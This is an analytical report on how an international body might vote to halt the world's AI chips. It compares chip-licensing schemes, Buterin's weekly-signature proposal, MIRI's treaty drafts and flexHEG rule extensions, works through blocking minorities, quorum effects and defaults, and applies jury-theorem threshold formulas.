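# Voting and quorum rules for a collective decision to halt global AI compute

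## What a vote to withhold chip authorization decides

Large AI models run on specialized chips, mostly graphics processors and similar accelerators, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Many people who work on AI policy think the processing power of these chips, which they call "compute", is the part of AI that governments could most easily control. Anyone can copy a model's files, whereas a chip has to come from a factory. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres.

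Some proposals would use this concentration to build an off switch. Each governed chip would need a signed, time-limited authorization, without which it would stop or drop to a restricted mode. An international body would issue the authorizations. Its members, which could be states or organizations, would each hold a vote or a signing key and decide together whether to renew them. If they did not renew the authorizations, most of the world's AI compute would stop.

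No body exists to vote on halting global AI compute. If one were created, a rule such as "two-thirds must agree" could make a halt very easy or very hard, depending on whether members vote on letting the chips run or on making them stop.

### How a chip can refuse to run

The mechanism is usually called offline licensing. The chip needs no live connection to a regulator, because someone can bring it the licence as a file. Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. This version relies on digital signatures. The regulator signs the licence file with a private key that only it holds, and the chip verifies the signature using a matching public key stored on the chip.

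Petrie's licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. When the chip starts up, it searches its memory for a licence and checks that the identity matches its own, the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used, the allowance is a sensible number, and the signature fits the regulator's public key. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter, and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and searches for another licence. If it finds none, it gives an error message and does no more computing until one arrives.

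The sample licence in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 cycles, which is six to eight days of work at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second, a normal speed for such chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder variant, in which a chip may keep running at reduced capacity after its licence runs out.

So a halt requires no stop command. The regulator issues no new licences, and the chips stop when their current ones expire. A halt is therefore never immediate. A body that signed weekly licences on Monday and saw something alarming on Tuesday would have to wait most of the week, unless it had another way to stop the chips.

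Several engineering details affect how well a vote to withhold licences would work. Petrie's licences expire by use, not by date, so an owner could save some up and keep working after a halt. Petrie proposes that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they grant more. The tamper-resistant memory that records used licences may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare, and weekly licences over five years come to about 260. A chip short of space would need longer licences, which would slow a halt. The manufacturer also holds the key that approves the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. Anyone with that key could install firmware that skips the licence check, whatever the members had voted.

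The regulator's own key is just as sensitive, since a thief could use it to issue licences. Petrie suggests guarding against this by requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. This security measure would also be a voting rule, with the chip itself checking that enough regulators had signed.

### Buterin's three weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, proposed a more drastic scheme in *d/acc* (2025), an essay that mostly argues for speeding up defensive technologies. Critics concerned with AI safety had replied that there might not be time for that, because very powerful AI could be only a few years off. Buterin took the objection seriously. He preferred to regulate AI through legal liability for the harm it does, but wrote that if he became convinced something more "muscular" was necessary, he would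 want the ability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity time to prepare.

He suggested fitting industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three out of three signatures once a week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The same three signatures would serve every machine in the world, and the hardware could also require a cryptographic proof that they had appeared on a public blockchain. There would then be no practical way to authorize one machine without authorizing all the others.

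Buterin's bodies could only stop everyone or no one, whereas Petrie's licence names a single chip, so a body issuing such licences could cut off one company or country and leave the rest alone. Buterin considered the all-or-nothing choice an advantage, because governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules and he thought militaries were the most likely source of a disaster. Such exemptions are harder to make when a shutdown is built into the hardware than when it relies on legal orders, and inspectors could verify a hardware shutdown with random checks. He also preferred equal limits for everyone to export controls, which he thought rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other.

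He also argues that the capability would do developers little harm until someone used it. Compute has mattered a great deal to AI quality across several generations of the technology, so he thinks cutting it by a factor of ten to a hundred could decide whether humans win a fast-moving struggle against a runaway system. Finally, he argues that the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

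Buterin wrote that both liability and the hardware pause "have holes in them" and are "only temporary stopgaps", because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The pause's effect may fade even sooner than this suggests. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. At those rates, better methods would make up for a tenfold cut in compute in about two years at the slowest and under seven months at the fastest. (Progress might well be slower with most of the chips off, since researchers need compute for their experiments.) A 90 to 99% cut would also leave many chips running. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million, so about 200,000 to 2 million would remain. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier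 model may take 10,000 or 100,000. Chips differ in power and the remaining ones might be widely scattered, but there could still be enough to train frontier models, so the scheme would slow AI development but would not by itself end it.

Buterin did not name the three bodies in his proposal or discuss how each would decide whether to sign. An international body decides by a vote of its members. If one of the three had fifteen member states and needed ten votes to sign, six of those states could stop the world's AI chips by withholding their votes.

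### Votes to run and votes to stop

Requiring three out of three signatures sets the strictest possible condition for running the chips, which makes halting them very easy. All three bodies must agree before the chips can run for another week, so any one of them can cause a halt by withholding its signature.

The general relation takes one line of arithmetic. Under a k-of-n rule, an act takes effect when at least k of n members approve it. Let the act be the renewal of the chips' authorization. Renewal fails when k − 1 members or fewer approve, and if everyone votes, that happens when at least n − (k − 1) refuse. The number of refusals that halts the chips is therefore

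n − k + 1.

This number, n − k + 1, is called the blocking minority, though it can be more than half the voters. It is the size of the smallest group whose refusal defeats an act. For Buterin's scheme it is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Since k and n − k + 1 add up to n + 1, raising the number of votes required to keep running by one lowers the number required to halt by one.

The usual thresholds are a simple majority, which is more than half of the votes, and a supermajority, which is any required share above one half, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. The table applies these thresholds to a 15-member body, first for a vote on renewal and then for a motion to halt, where the chips keep running unless the motion passes. All thresholds are shares of the full membership.

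| What the 15 members vote on | Votes needed to pass | Members needed to halt, all 15 voting | Members needed to halt, 4 absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal by simple majority | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Renewal by two-thirds | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Renewal by all members | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Motion to halt by two-thirds | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In a body of 15 members, a two-thirds rule requires 10 votes. If the rule applies to renewing authorization, 6 members can stop the chips, whereas if it applies to a motion to halt, stopping them takes 10. A treaty article providing that "decisions on compute require a two-thirds majority" would leave its most important point unsettled, which is whether the 10 votes are needed to continue or to halt. With full attendance, every halt rule has an equivalent renewal rule, and vice versa. A motion to halt that needs 10 votes stops the chips in exactly the same cases as a renewal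 that needs only 6, although renewing authorizations on 6 votes out of 15 would strike most people as reckless.

The difference comes from the default outcome, which is what happens to the chips if the body reaches no decision. The default is a halt if authorization expires on a fixed date unless the body renews it (a default-lapse design), and continued operation if the chips run until the body passes a motion to halt them. High thresholds favour the default in both designs. Even a simple majority favours it slightly when the number of members is even, because a tie leaves the default in place. With 14 members, a seven-seven tie stops the chips under a renewal vote and keeps them running under a motion to halt.

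The choice of voting rule depends on whether one fears a false halt, which stops compute when the danger is not real, more than a missed halt, which lets compute run when it is. Raising the threshold for renewing authorization makes missed halts less likely and false halts more likely. Raising the threshold for a motion to halt has the opposite effect.

Restarting compute also needs a rule. In a renewal system, the chips come back on when k members sign again, so a 10-of-15 rule lets six members stop compute but requires ten to resume it. The system therefore has asymmetric thresholds for stopping and resuming, even though the designer set only one number. Under a motion to halt, the designer has to write a separate rule for lifting the halt. If lifting it also takes ten votes, any six members can keep the chips off once ten have voted to turn them off.

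Weighted voting gives members unequal numbers of votes, for example by population, money or compute. The formula still holds when applied to votes instead of members. If there are 100 votes and renewal needs 66, then 35 votes are enough to halt, and one large member might hold that many alone.

### Members who do not vote

The last column of the table shows the effect of absences. If renewal takes ten approvals from the full membership, staying away has the same effect as refusing. With four members absent, two refusals among the other eleven stop the chips, and with six absent, the chips stop even if nobody votes against renewal. If a motion to halt needs ten votes from the full membership, absences instead favor keeping the chips running. With four members absent, ten of the eleven present must support the halt, and with six absent, a halt is impossible.

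Many assemblies avoid this by counting only the votes cast. Two-thirds of eleven, rounded up, is eight, so with four members away a renewal would need eight approvals, and four refusals would defeat it. But a chip that checks signatures cannot apply such a rule, because it can only compare the number of signatures it receives with a fixed number. It cannot determine how many members attended a meeting, or whether a signature is missing because of a refusal, an abstention, a lost key or a broken network link. If members want to count only votes cast, they have to do so at the meeting and then have an official or a shared key sign for the whole body. The chip cannot check their count, so the rule is only as secure as the key used to sign.

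Unanimity requires every member to vote yes, while consensus requires only that no member objects. People often use the words interchangeably, but the difference matters for a weekly renewal. A single absence halts the world's AI chips if renewal requires unanimity, whereas under consensus a member has to attend and object to halt them. When the motion is instead to halt compute, consensus lets any single member keep it running by objecting.

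A body that counts only votes cast will usually want a quorum, the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. Otherwise three members at a poorly attended meeting could decide for fifteen. But a quorum again lets members affect the outcome by staying away. Suppose the quorum is ten and six of the fifteen members are absent. The remaining nine can't make a valid decision, so the chips stop if authorization has to be renewed and keep running if a halt needs a motion. Six members who want that default can therefore get it without having to cast or defend a vote.

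### Where things stood in late 2026

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within a year if they had certain common security features, and read Nvidia's documentation as implying that its H100 chip had them. A sturdier version built into new hardware would take two to four years. The firmware version would still be vulnerable to physical tampering, though Petrie thought this would be hard to do on thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies, but one that depends on manufacturers including it in future hardware, probably because a regulation or treaty requires them to. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, of which four include kill switches and three include offline licensing through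 firmware.

The fallback for older chips without built-in security is to gather them in monitored facilities and, if all else fails, cut the power while inspectors watch. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that to work, since an operator can switch off a whole facility from a single point. But a data centre with power keeps running until someone shuts it off, so for older chips even a body that voted on renewals would in practice be issuing orders to halt, and would need owners or host governments to carry them out. It would also need to know where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner but has located the buildings that house only 15% of them, in a survey that looked just for large sites.

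Slowing AI down became a matter of open political debate in 2026, but the world came little closer to having a body that could halt it. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for slower progress in AI capabilities (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, and those of xAI and Microsoft indicated agreement (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had already signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

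None of this amounted to support for an off switch. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

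President Trump rejected even the slowdown. He told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and dismissed the companies' warnings as a hoax. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response, with a vague mention of possible future laws. The same government had shown in June that it could act alone to halt particular models, though not chips, when it used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks.

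Governments had even less in place between them. China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Such a channel lets the two governments talk but gives neither a vote over the other's data centres. Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which assess evidence and try to build agreement. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, says a handful of companies and the few governments that host them control the "brakes" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The next chance to review the two UN bodies, and perhaps strengthen them, is in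 2027 or 2028, according to the same article.

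## What published proposals say about voting

Published proposals for limiting AI describe in detail which computing work to restrict and how to detect violations, but most give far less detail on how an international body would vote on these matters. Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are exceptions. MIRI is a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The drafts, published about two months apart in late 2025, set the same limits on AI training but have very different voting rules.

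### A council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would ban the training of large new AI models, meaning any that take more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. Training is the computing that produces a model, and floating-point operations are the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Developers could still train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and could keep running the models they already had.

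Frontier training would therefore stop when the treaty took effect, without a further vote. After that, members would vote on whether to tighten or loosen the limits. Neither MIRI draft explicitly gives its council the power to switch off all AI chips.

Under the September treaty, an Executive Council of 15 states would make most decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms. Each state would have one vote, and the permanent five would have no veto. Most of the council's decisions would need a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing the Director-General, who runs the agency's staff, would need two-thirds. The quorum would also be two-thirds, so ten members would have to attend.

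If waiting for the council would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the number of chips an owner may hold without monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would first seek consensus. If it found none within 24 hours, it would decide by a majority of those present and voting.

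In this default-lapse design, the restriction lapses, whereas in the chip-licensing schemes the permission to compute does. If all 15 members vote, keeping an emergency limit in force takes eight votes. If only ten attend and all vote, six votes are enough to keep it and five to defeat it, because a tie counts as rejection. Six members could also make the limit lapse by staying away, which would leave the council without a quorum.

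The treaty makes it easier to raise the limit of 10^24 FLOP for everyone than to exempt particular activities from it, which was probably an oversight. Exempting activities such as safety tests or medical technology requires a two-thirds vote of the council. Raising the limit counts as an ordinary technical change, so it needs only a proposal from the Director-General and a simple majority.

The draft sets no voting rule for the agency's other powers to stop computing. The agency may pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, "until they deem it safe". It may also require owners to power off any AI hardware whose use it cannot verify. The draft does not specify who within the agency would give these orders, or whether the council would have to vote first. It does set a default for requests to train medium-sized models. These count as approved if the agency does not respond within 30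 days, but the agency can give notice that it needs longer as often as it likes.

### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) kept the 10^24 limit, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but reduced the council to two initial members, the United States and China. Any "proactive" decision would need consensus to pass. Each government could also veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff.

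The Director-General could still make urgent changes for 30 days, after which both governments would have to approve them. Either government could end an emergency limit by withholding approval, whereas it would take eight states to defeat one in a full September council. The wording does not make clear whether one government could veto the limit before the 30 days were up.

For medium-sized training runs, the agreement reverses the September treaty's default, under which a run could eventually go ahead if no one responded. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. Once a run is under way, the technical staff can order a pause, but this is one of the staff decisions that either government can veto. Read literally, the agreement lets either government alone prevent a run from starting or keep one going.

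The council must approve "challenge inspections", which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The September draft required a majority for this, but the November draft requires consensus between the two rivals, so the government under suspicion could refuse. Presumably it could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's own intelligence services and on a "Protective Actions" clause that appears in both drafts. The clause allows any member state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence to sabotage or even bomb the project as a last resort. This is the most drastic way of stopping AI development in either draft, and it needs no vote, though the council reviews the action afterwards.

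MIRI changed the structure because, according to Scher and colleagues, decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities, and no AI agreement would work without the two countries that lead the field. They add that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to consent to changes. The drafters left it to negotiation whether other powerful states would join the council later. A later MIRI text, *Summary*, describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of those two countries.

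The argument about speed is only partly convincing. Two governments can reach consensus faster than fifteen, but the September council did not need consensus and could have acted over the objections of the United States or China. The smaller council can do nothing new unless both members agree. The geopolitical argument is better, because losing a vote might not change what the United States or China did.

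MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends the arrangement by comparing it to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. It describes a plausible starting point in which one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about building it. Consensus works badly in that situation because, if new evidence seemed to call for tighter limits, the less worried government would decide whether those limits lasted beyond the 30 days.

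### Who could lift the limits

Both drafts are of unlimited duration, and their articles on duration and amendment set no date or test for ending the ban. The halt is still meant to be temporary. MIRI says the purpose of the halt is to buy time to solve the problems that superintelligence presents, "so that the halt can be concluded".

Under the September treaty, ending the ban would require an amendment. A third of the member states must support considering a proposal, and every member state must then accept it. An easier route is for the council to recommend the amendment, which then passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. This is a consensus rule in which silence counts as consent. On either route, a single state could keep the ban in place, and if the treaty had as many parties as the Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 governments would each have that power.

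But the council can also change the numbers by majority vote, and only "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose require an amendment. If the council raised the training limit a hundredfold, the treaty would still contain a ban, but one that prohibited far less. The draft does not define "fundamental", so ending the halt might take eight votes or the consent of every member, depending on how the word is interpreted.

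The November agreement is clearer. An amendment takes effect when the council reaches consensus, so the United States and China could lift the ban together but not alone. Other countries may only make recommendations, even those that have put their chips under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues want the consensus requirement to protect against short-term pressure to weaken the limits and to restrain "overzealous actors" who might impose pointless restrictions. It does both because it favours the rules already in force.

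The paper's commentary suggests what the two governments might look for before lifting the ban. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have a record of solving problems over several years and should broadly agree that their methods work. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions would not bind the council because they are not in the articles.

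The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 has a similar gap. Its signatories, who number in the tens of thousands, want a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They named no one to judge whether either condition has been met. That is normal for a short public appeal, but a treaty would have to specify who decides which scientists count, how many can dissent before a consensus is no longer broad, and whether public support means opinion polls, referendums or votes by governments. In practice the body that votes on lifting the ban would answer these questions, and under MIRI's November agreement that body would be two governments.

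A country also could not escape the limits by withdrawing. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the country must give up its larger groups of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it could still face Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues considered backing this up with hardware. The United States and China could install "mutual killswitches" that would let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, new chips could require continuing approval from several countries, which would withhold it from any country that withdrew. The second idea resembles the authorization schemes this report covers, but it would be meant to punish one country for leaving, not to halt AI everywhere. Scher and colleagues left out both ideas to keep deterrence to a minimum.

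### Rules that expire unless members sign

The most detailed discussion of voting by signature is in a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. A flexHEG would be a small extra processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with an AI chip, that checks what the chip does and can block forbidden work. No one has built one suitable for large-scale use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine countries agreeing on a set of rules for these devices to enforce, for example that a chip may not help train a very large model unless the model passes safety checks. (Petrie also designed the licence scheme described earlier.)

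In the proposal's basic version, a change to the rules needs every member's signature. The members would be a small number of major states or groups of states, whose keys the manufacturer would build into each device. Each version of the rules lasts for a fixed time, perhaps three months, although the first versions might last only one month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. A clock in the device measures this time, so owners could not save up permission as they could with Petrie's earlier licences. The device locks when the time runs out unless a smaller share of the members, such as a majority, signs an extension of the current rules.

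Aarne and Petrie want unanimity for new rules so that no group can use them to pursue its own political goals. They acknowledge the price, which is that the member most willing to take risks decides whether a new restriction passes. Adding members makes this worse, since one of them is likely to be more tolerant of risk than anyone already there. The alternative is a k-of-n rule, perhaps with more votes for some states and even a vote for some large companies, but they expect major states to insist on a veto. (They put the votes a state needs for a veto at n − k, which is one short of the blocking minority.)

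The power to extend the rules exists to stop any one member from locking every device in the world by refusing to sign the next version, or from demanding concessions in return for its signature. The worst case is a member that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Extensions that need only one member's signature are vulnerable to double-signing. Suppose all the members agree on stricter rules after discovering a new danger. One member could sign the new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed.

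Requiring more signatures for an extension makes double-signing harder but hostage-taking easier. If e of the n members must sign an extension, then e members acting together can secretly keep the old rules alive, while the blocking minority, n − e + 1, can lock the chips:

| Signatures needed to extend, out of 5 | Members who could secretly double-sign | Members who could block an extension |
|---|---|---|
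| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A simple majority balances the two dangers when the number of members is odd, but it gives little protection against either when there are few members. In Aarne and Petrie's example of three members, any two could block an extension and make demands of the third. If one danger is worse than the other, a simple majority may also be the wrong threshold. A refusal to extend is public, so other governments can respond to it, but double-signing might go unnoticed for months.

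Aarne and Petrie therefore also suggest technical remedies. Chips could prove remotely which version of the rules they are running, and could be built so that they never return to an older one. A government could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them at a secret site. Each member could also keep its signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this last option to future research.

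Aarne and Petrie do not discuss one consequence of requiring unanimity to change the rules but only a majority to extend them. If four of five members want stricter rules, the fifth can block them. But any three of the four can refuse to extend the current rules, which locks every chip. The majority therefore has to choose between rules it thinks are dangerous and a complete stop. It could threaten a stop to win over the fifth member, which would again be hostage-taking, though possibly for a good purpose. Aarne and Petrie recognize that some people would welcome such leverage, for instance to obtain more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

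This choice would be less drastic if chips fell back to a permanent baseline of permitted uses when their rules expired, instead of locking. Small groups of chips with slow connections might still be able to run anything, and larger groups might be able to run models that the authorities had once approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, since no later vote could take these uses away. They think it could make extensions unnecessary and k-of-n voting more acceptable, because a country would lose less if it were outvoted. But the baseline would be very hard to build into early devices, and major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

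Under one proposal, members might deliberately keep the single-member veto if chips for research could be separated from chips for everyday services. One member's refusal would then stop the development of more powerful AI without cutting off critical services. The justification would be that such development affects everyone and should have the consent of every major power.

Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can be loosened but never tightened. After a serious accident, countries might introduce new chips that allowed almost no large-scale uses, then approve uses one at a time. This would suit countries that had already halted AI compute and wanted to restart cautiously, but they could not withdraw a permission that turned out to be dangerous.

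Elsewhere in their report, Aarne and Petrie describe a rule that makes a halt as difficult as possible. Each chip would need an operating licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. They offer this as protection against abuse of power. It is the reverse of Buterin's scheme, in which any one of three bodies can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Under Aarne and Petrie's rule, a single state that disagreed about the danger, or wanted to be the only supplier of licences, could keep the world's chips running during a halt that all the others supported.

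Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if chips were used only to verify what each country was doing, with enforcement left to governments, than if the rules were built into the chips. If one country cheated, the others could respond immediately. With built-in rules, a country that found a way around them would gain a lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

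### Proposals that leave the voting open

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which describes chip licensing as a "pause button", proposes that a "central authority" issue and renew the licences. This authority could be a national regulator or a treaty body. "Key stakeholders" would approve or refuse renewals according to current risks, but the section on licensing does not specify who these stakeholders are or how many of them must agree. The same details are missing from a related idea in the paper, which would require several parties to jointly authorize the release of a finished AI model.

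According to the licensing section, renewals could be automatic under normal conditions, with refusals reserved for high-risk cases. Chips would still stop if their licences weren't renewed. But if a computer renews them every time until someone intervenes, members who want a halt have to win a decision to stop the renewals, just as they would have to win a decision to stop chips that ran without licences. Automatic renewal would prevent accidental halts caused by absent or quarrelling members, but it would also remove the main reason for choosing licences that expire, which is that inaction leads to a halt.

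The paper also refers to Intelsat, the international satellite organization, citing work by MacAskill and Hadshar. It treats Intelsat as a precedent for tracking who owns AI chips and where they are, and as a possible model for the body that would maintain the register. The comparison does not cover how members of such a body should vote on a halt.

A third proposal would let technical experts judge when a model's development must pause. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would require close oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. A network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set that amount and examine the models. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the member states would have to pause its development.

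Scholefield and colleagues do not explain how the institutes would reach a joint decision, and their wording supports two different defaults if the institutes disagree. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. A divided network would presumably not be convinced, so development could not continue. But the next sentence requires a pause only "if AISIs determine" that the risk is unacceptable. Under that wording, development could continue during a disagreement because the institutes would not have made that determination. The paper lists seven institutes or similar bodies, and a four-to-three split among them could lead to either outcome.

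The decision to pause might not even be joint. According to another part of the paper, only the institute in the developer's own country may be able to run the most sensitive tests, and the other institutes would have to recognize its results. A pause could then depend on one national institute, whose government might have a lot to lose from pausing.

Their review of earlier proposals finds more discussion of how often to revise limits on training than of the majority needed to revise them. Miotti and Wasil, for example, would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Heim and Koessler think revisions might be necessary every couple of months. Cass-Beggs and others would ban the most dangerous AI development until "adequate safety and control mechanisms" exist, which again raises the question of who decides that they do.

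### The rules side by side

The table below compares the proposals. "Stop" means different things in different rows, because MIRI's councils vote on training limits, whereas the chip schemes can stop the hardware itself. Aarne and Petrie do not fix the number of members, so the figures for their schemes are calculated for five members, with three signatures needed for an extension. Their report also leaves open whether an extension can revive chips that have already locked, and the figures are calculated as if it can.

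| Proposal and decision | Votes to stop | Votes to resume | Default outcome | Treatment of absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, September 2025: tighter training limits, council of 15 | 8 to keep an emergency limit beyond 30 days (6 if only 10 attend) | 8 to raise the limits (6 if only 10 attend); all member states to amend the treaty | Emergency limit lapses, original ban stays | Only votes cast count, but 6 absences break the quorum |
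| Scher and colleagues, November 2025: tighter training limits, council of 2 | 2 | 2 | Emergency limit lapses, original ban stays | No quorum given; a missing approval lets the emergency limit lapse |
| Scher and colleagues: one medium-sized training run | 1, before it starts | 2 | Run does not start | Same effect as refusing |
| Aarne and Petrie: all sign new rules, majority extends old ones | 3 refusals to extend | 3 for the old rules, 5 for new ones | Chips lock or fall back to a baseline | Same effect as refusing |
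| Aarne and Petrie: any one state's licence is enough | 5 refusals | 1 | Chips stop if no state signs | Same effect as refusing |
| Buterin: three bodies sign every week | 1 refusal | 3 | Chips stop within a week | Same effect as refusing |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*: licence renewal | Not specified | Not specified | Chips stop, unless renewal is automatic | Not specified |
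| Scholefield and colleagues: pausing a model's development | Not specified | Not specified | Unclear | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence: ban on development | Not specified | Two conditions, no judge named | Ban continues once in force | Not specified |

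## How many votes a halt should need when members can be wrong

The thresholds in these proposals mostly reflect political concerns, such as how much leverage one state should have over the rest. Mathematicians and economists have long studied the narrower problem of how a group should vote when each member may be mistaken. Their results apply most directly if all members want to halt compute when the danger is real and let it run otherwise, and disagree only about whether the danger is real.

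### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the founding result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member picks the correct answer with the same probability p, above one half, and the members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then the chance that a simple majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

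If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three members, 90% with nine, and 95% with fifteen. If members do worse than chance, larger groups do worse than smaller ones. When each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem does not distinguish between a false halt and a missed halt. A body that could switch off the world's AI chips would need to, because one mistake could do far more harm than the other and the danger might only rarely be real.

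### The threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) found the rule with the lowest expected loss. It depends on the number of members n, their accuracy p, the pre-vote estimate π of the probability that the danger is real, the loss F from a false halt, and the loss M from a missed halt.

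Suppose v of the n members vote to halt. A member who is right 70% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to vote for a halt when the danger is real as when it is not. Each vote to halt therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3, or p/(1 − p) in general, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Votes on opposite sides cancel, so after the count the odds of danger are

π/(1 − π) × (p/(1 − p))^(2v − n).

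Halting is the cheaper choice when the probability of danger times M is greater than the probability of no danger times F, which means when the odds of danger exceed F/M. Taking logarithms and solving for v gives the rule. The body should halt when

v > n/2 + [ln(F/M) − ln(π/(1 − π))] / [2 ln(p/(1 − p))].

The number of votes needed for a halt should be half the members plus a correction. The correction is zero, so a simple majority is best, if a false halt and a missed halt would be equally harmful and the danger is as likely to be real as not. The threshold should be higher if the danger is less likely or a false halt would do more harm, and lower if a missed halt would do more harm.

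In this example, nine members are each right 70% of the time, and the prior probability of danger is 5%. If a missed halt and a false halt are equally harmful, the formula gives 6.24, so a halt should need seven votes. If a missed halt is 100 times as harmful, it gives 3.52, so four votes should be enough. The table shows the error rates at four thresholds and the harm ratios that would justify each threshold.

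| Votes needed to halt, out of 9 | False halts when there is no danger | Missed halts when there is danger | Best rule, at a 5% prior, if a missed halt costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.002% | 7,200 to 39,000 times a false halt |
| 4 | 27% | 2.5% | 44 to 241 times |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 8 to 44 times |
| 7 | 0.4% | 54% | 0.3 to 1.5 times |

Under the four-vote rule, the body halts even when members split four to five against halting and their votes have lowered the probability of danger from 5% to 2.2%. If a missed danger is 100 times as harmful as a false halt, a 5% danger would justify stopping the chips before anyone had voted, so the members are in effect voting on whether to call off a halt. This supports a default-lapse design with a renewal threshold of six votes out of nine. The drawback is that about 84% of halts under the four-vote rule would be false.

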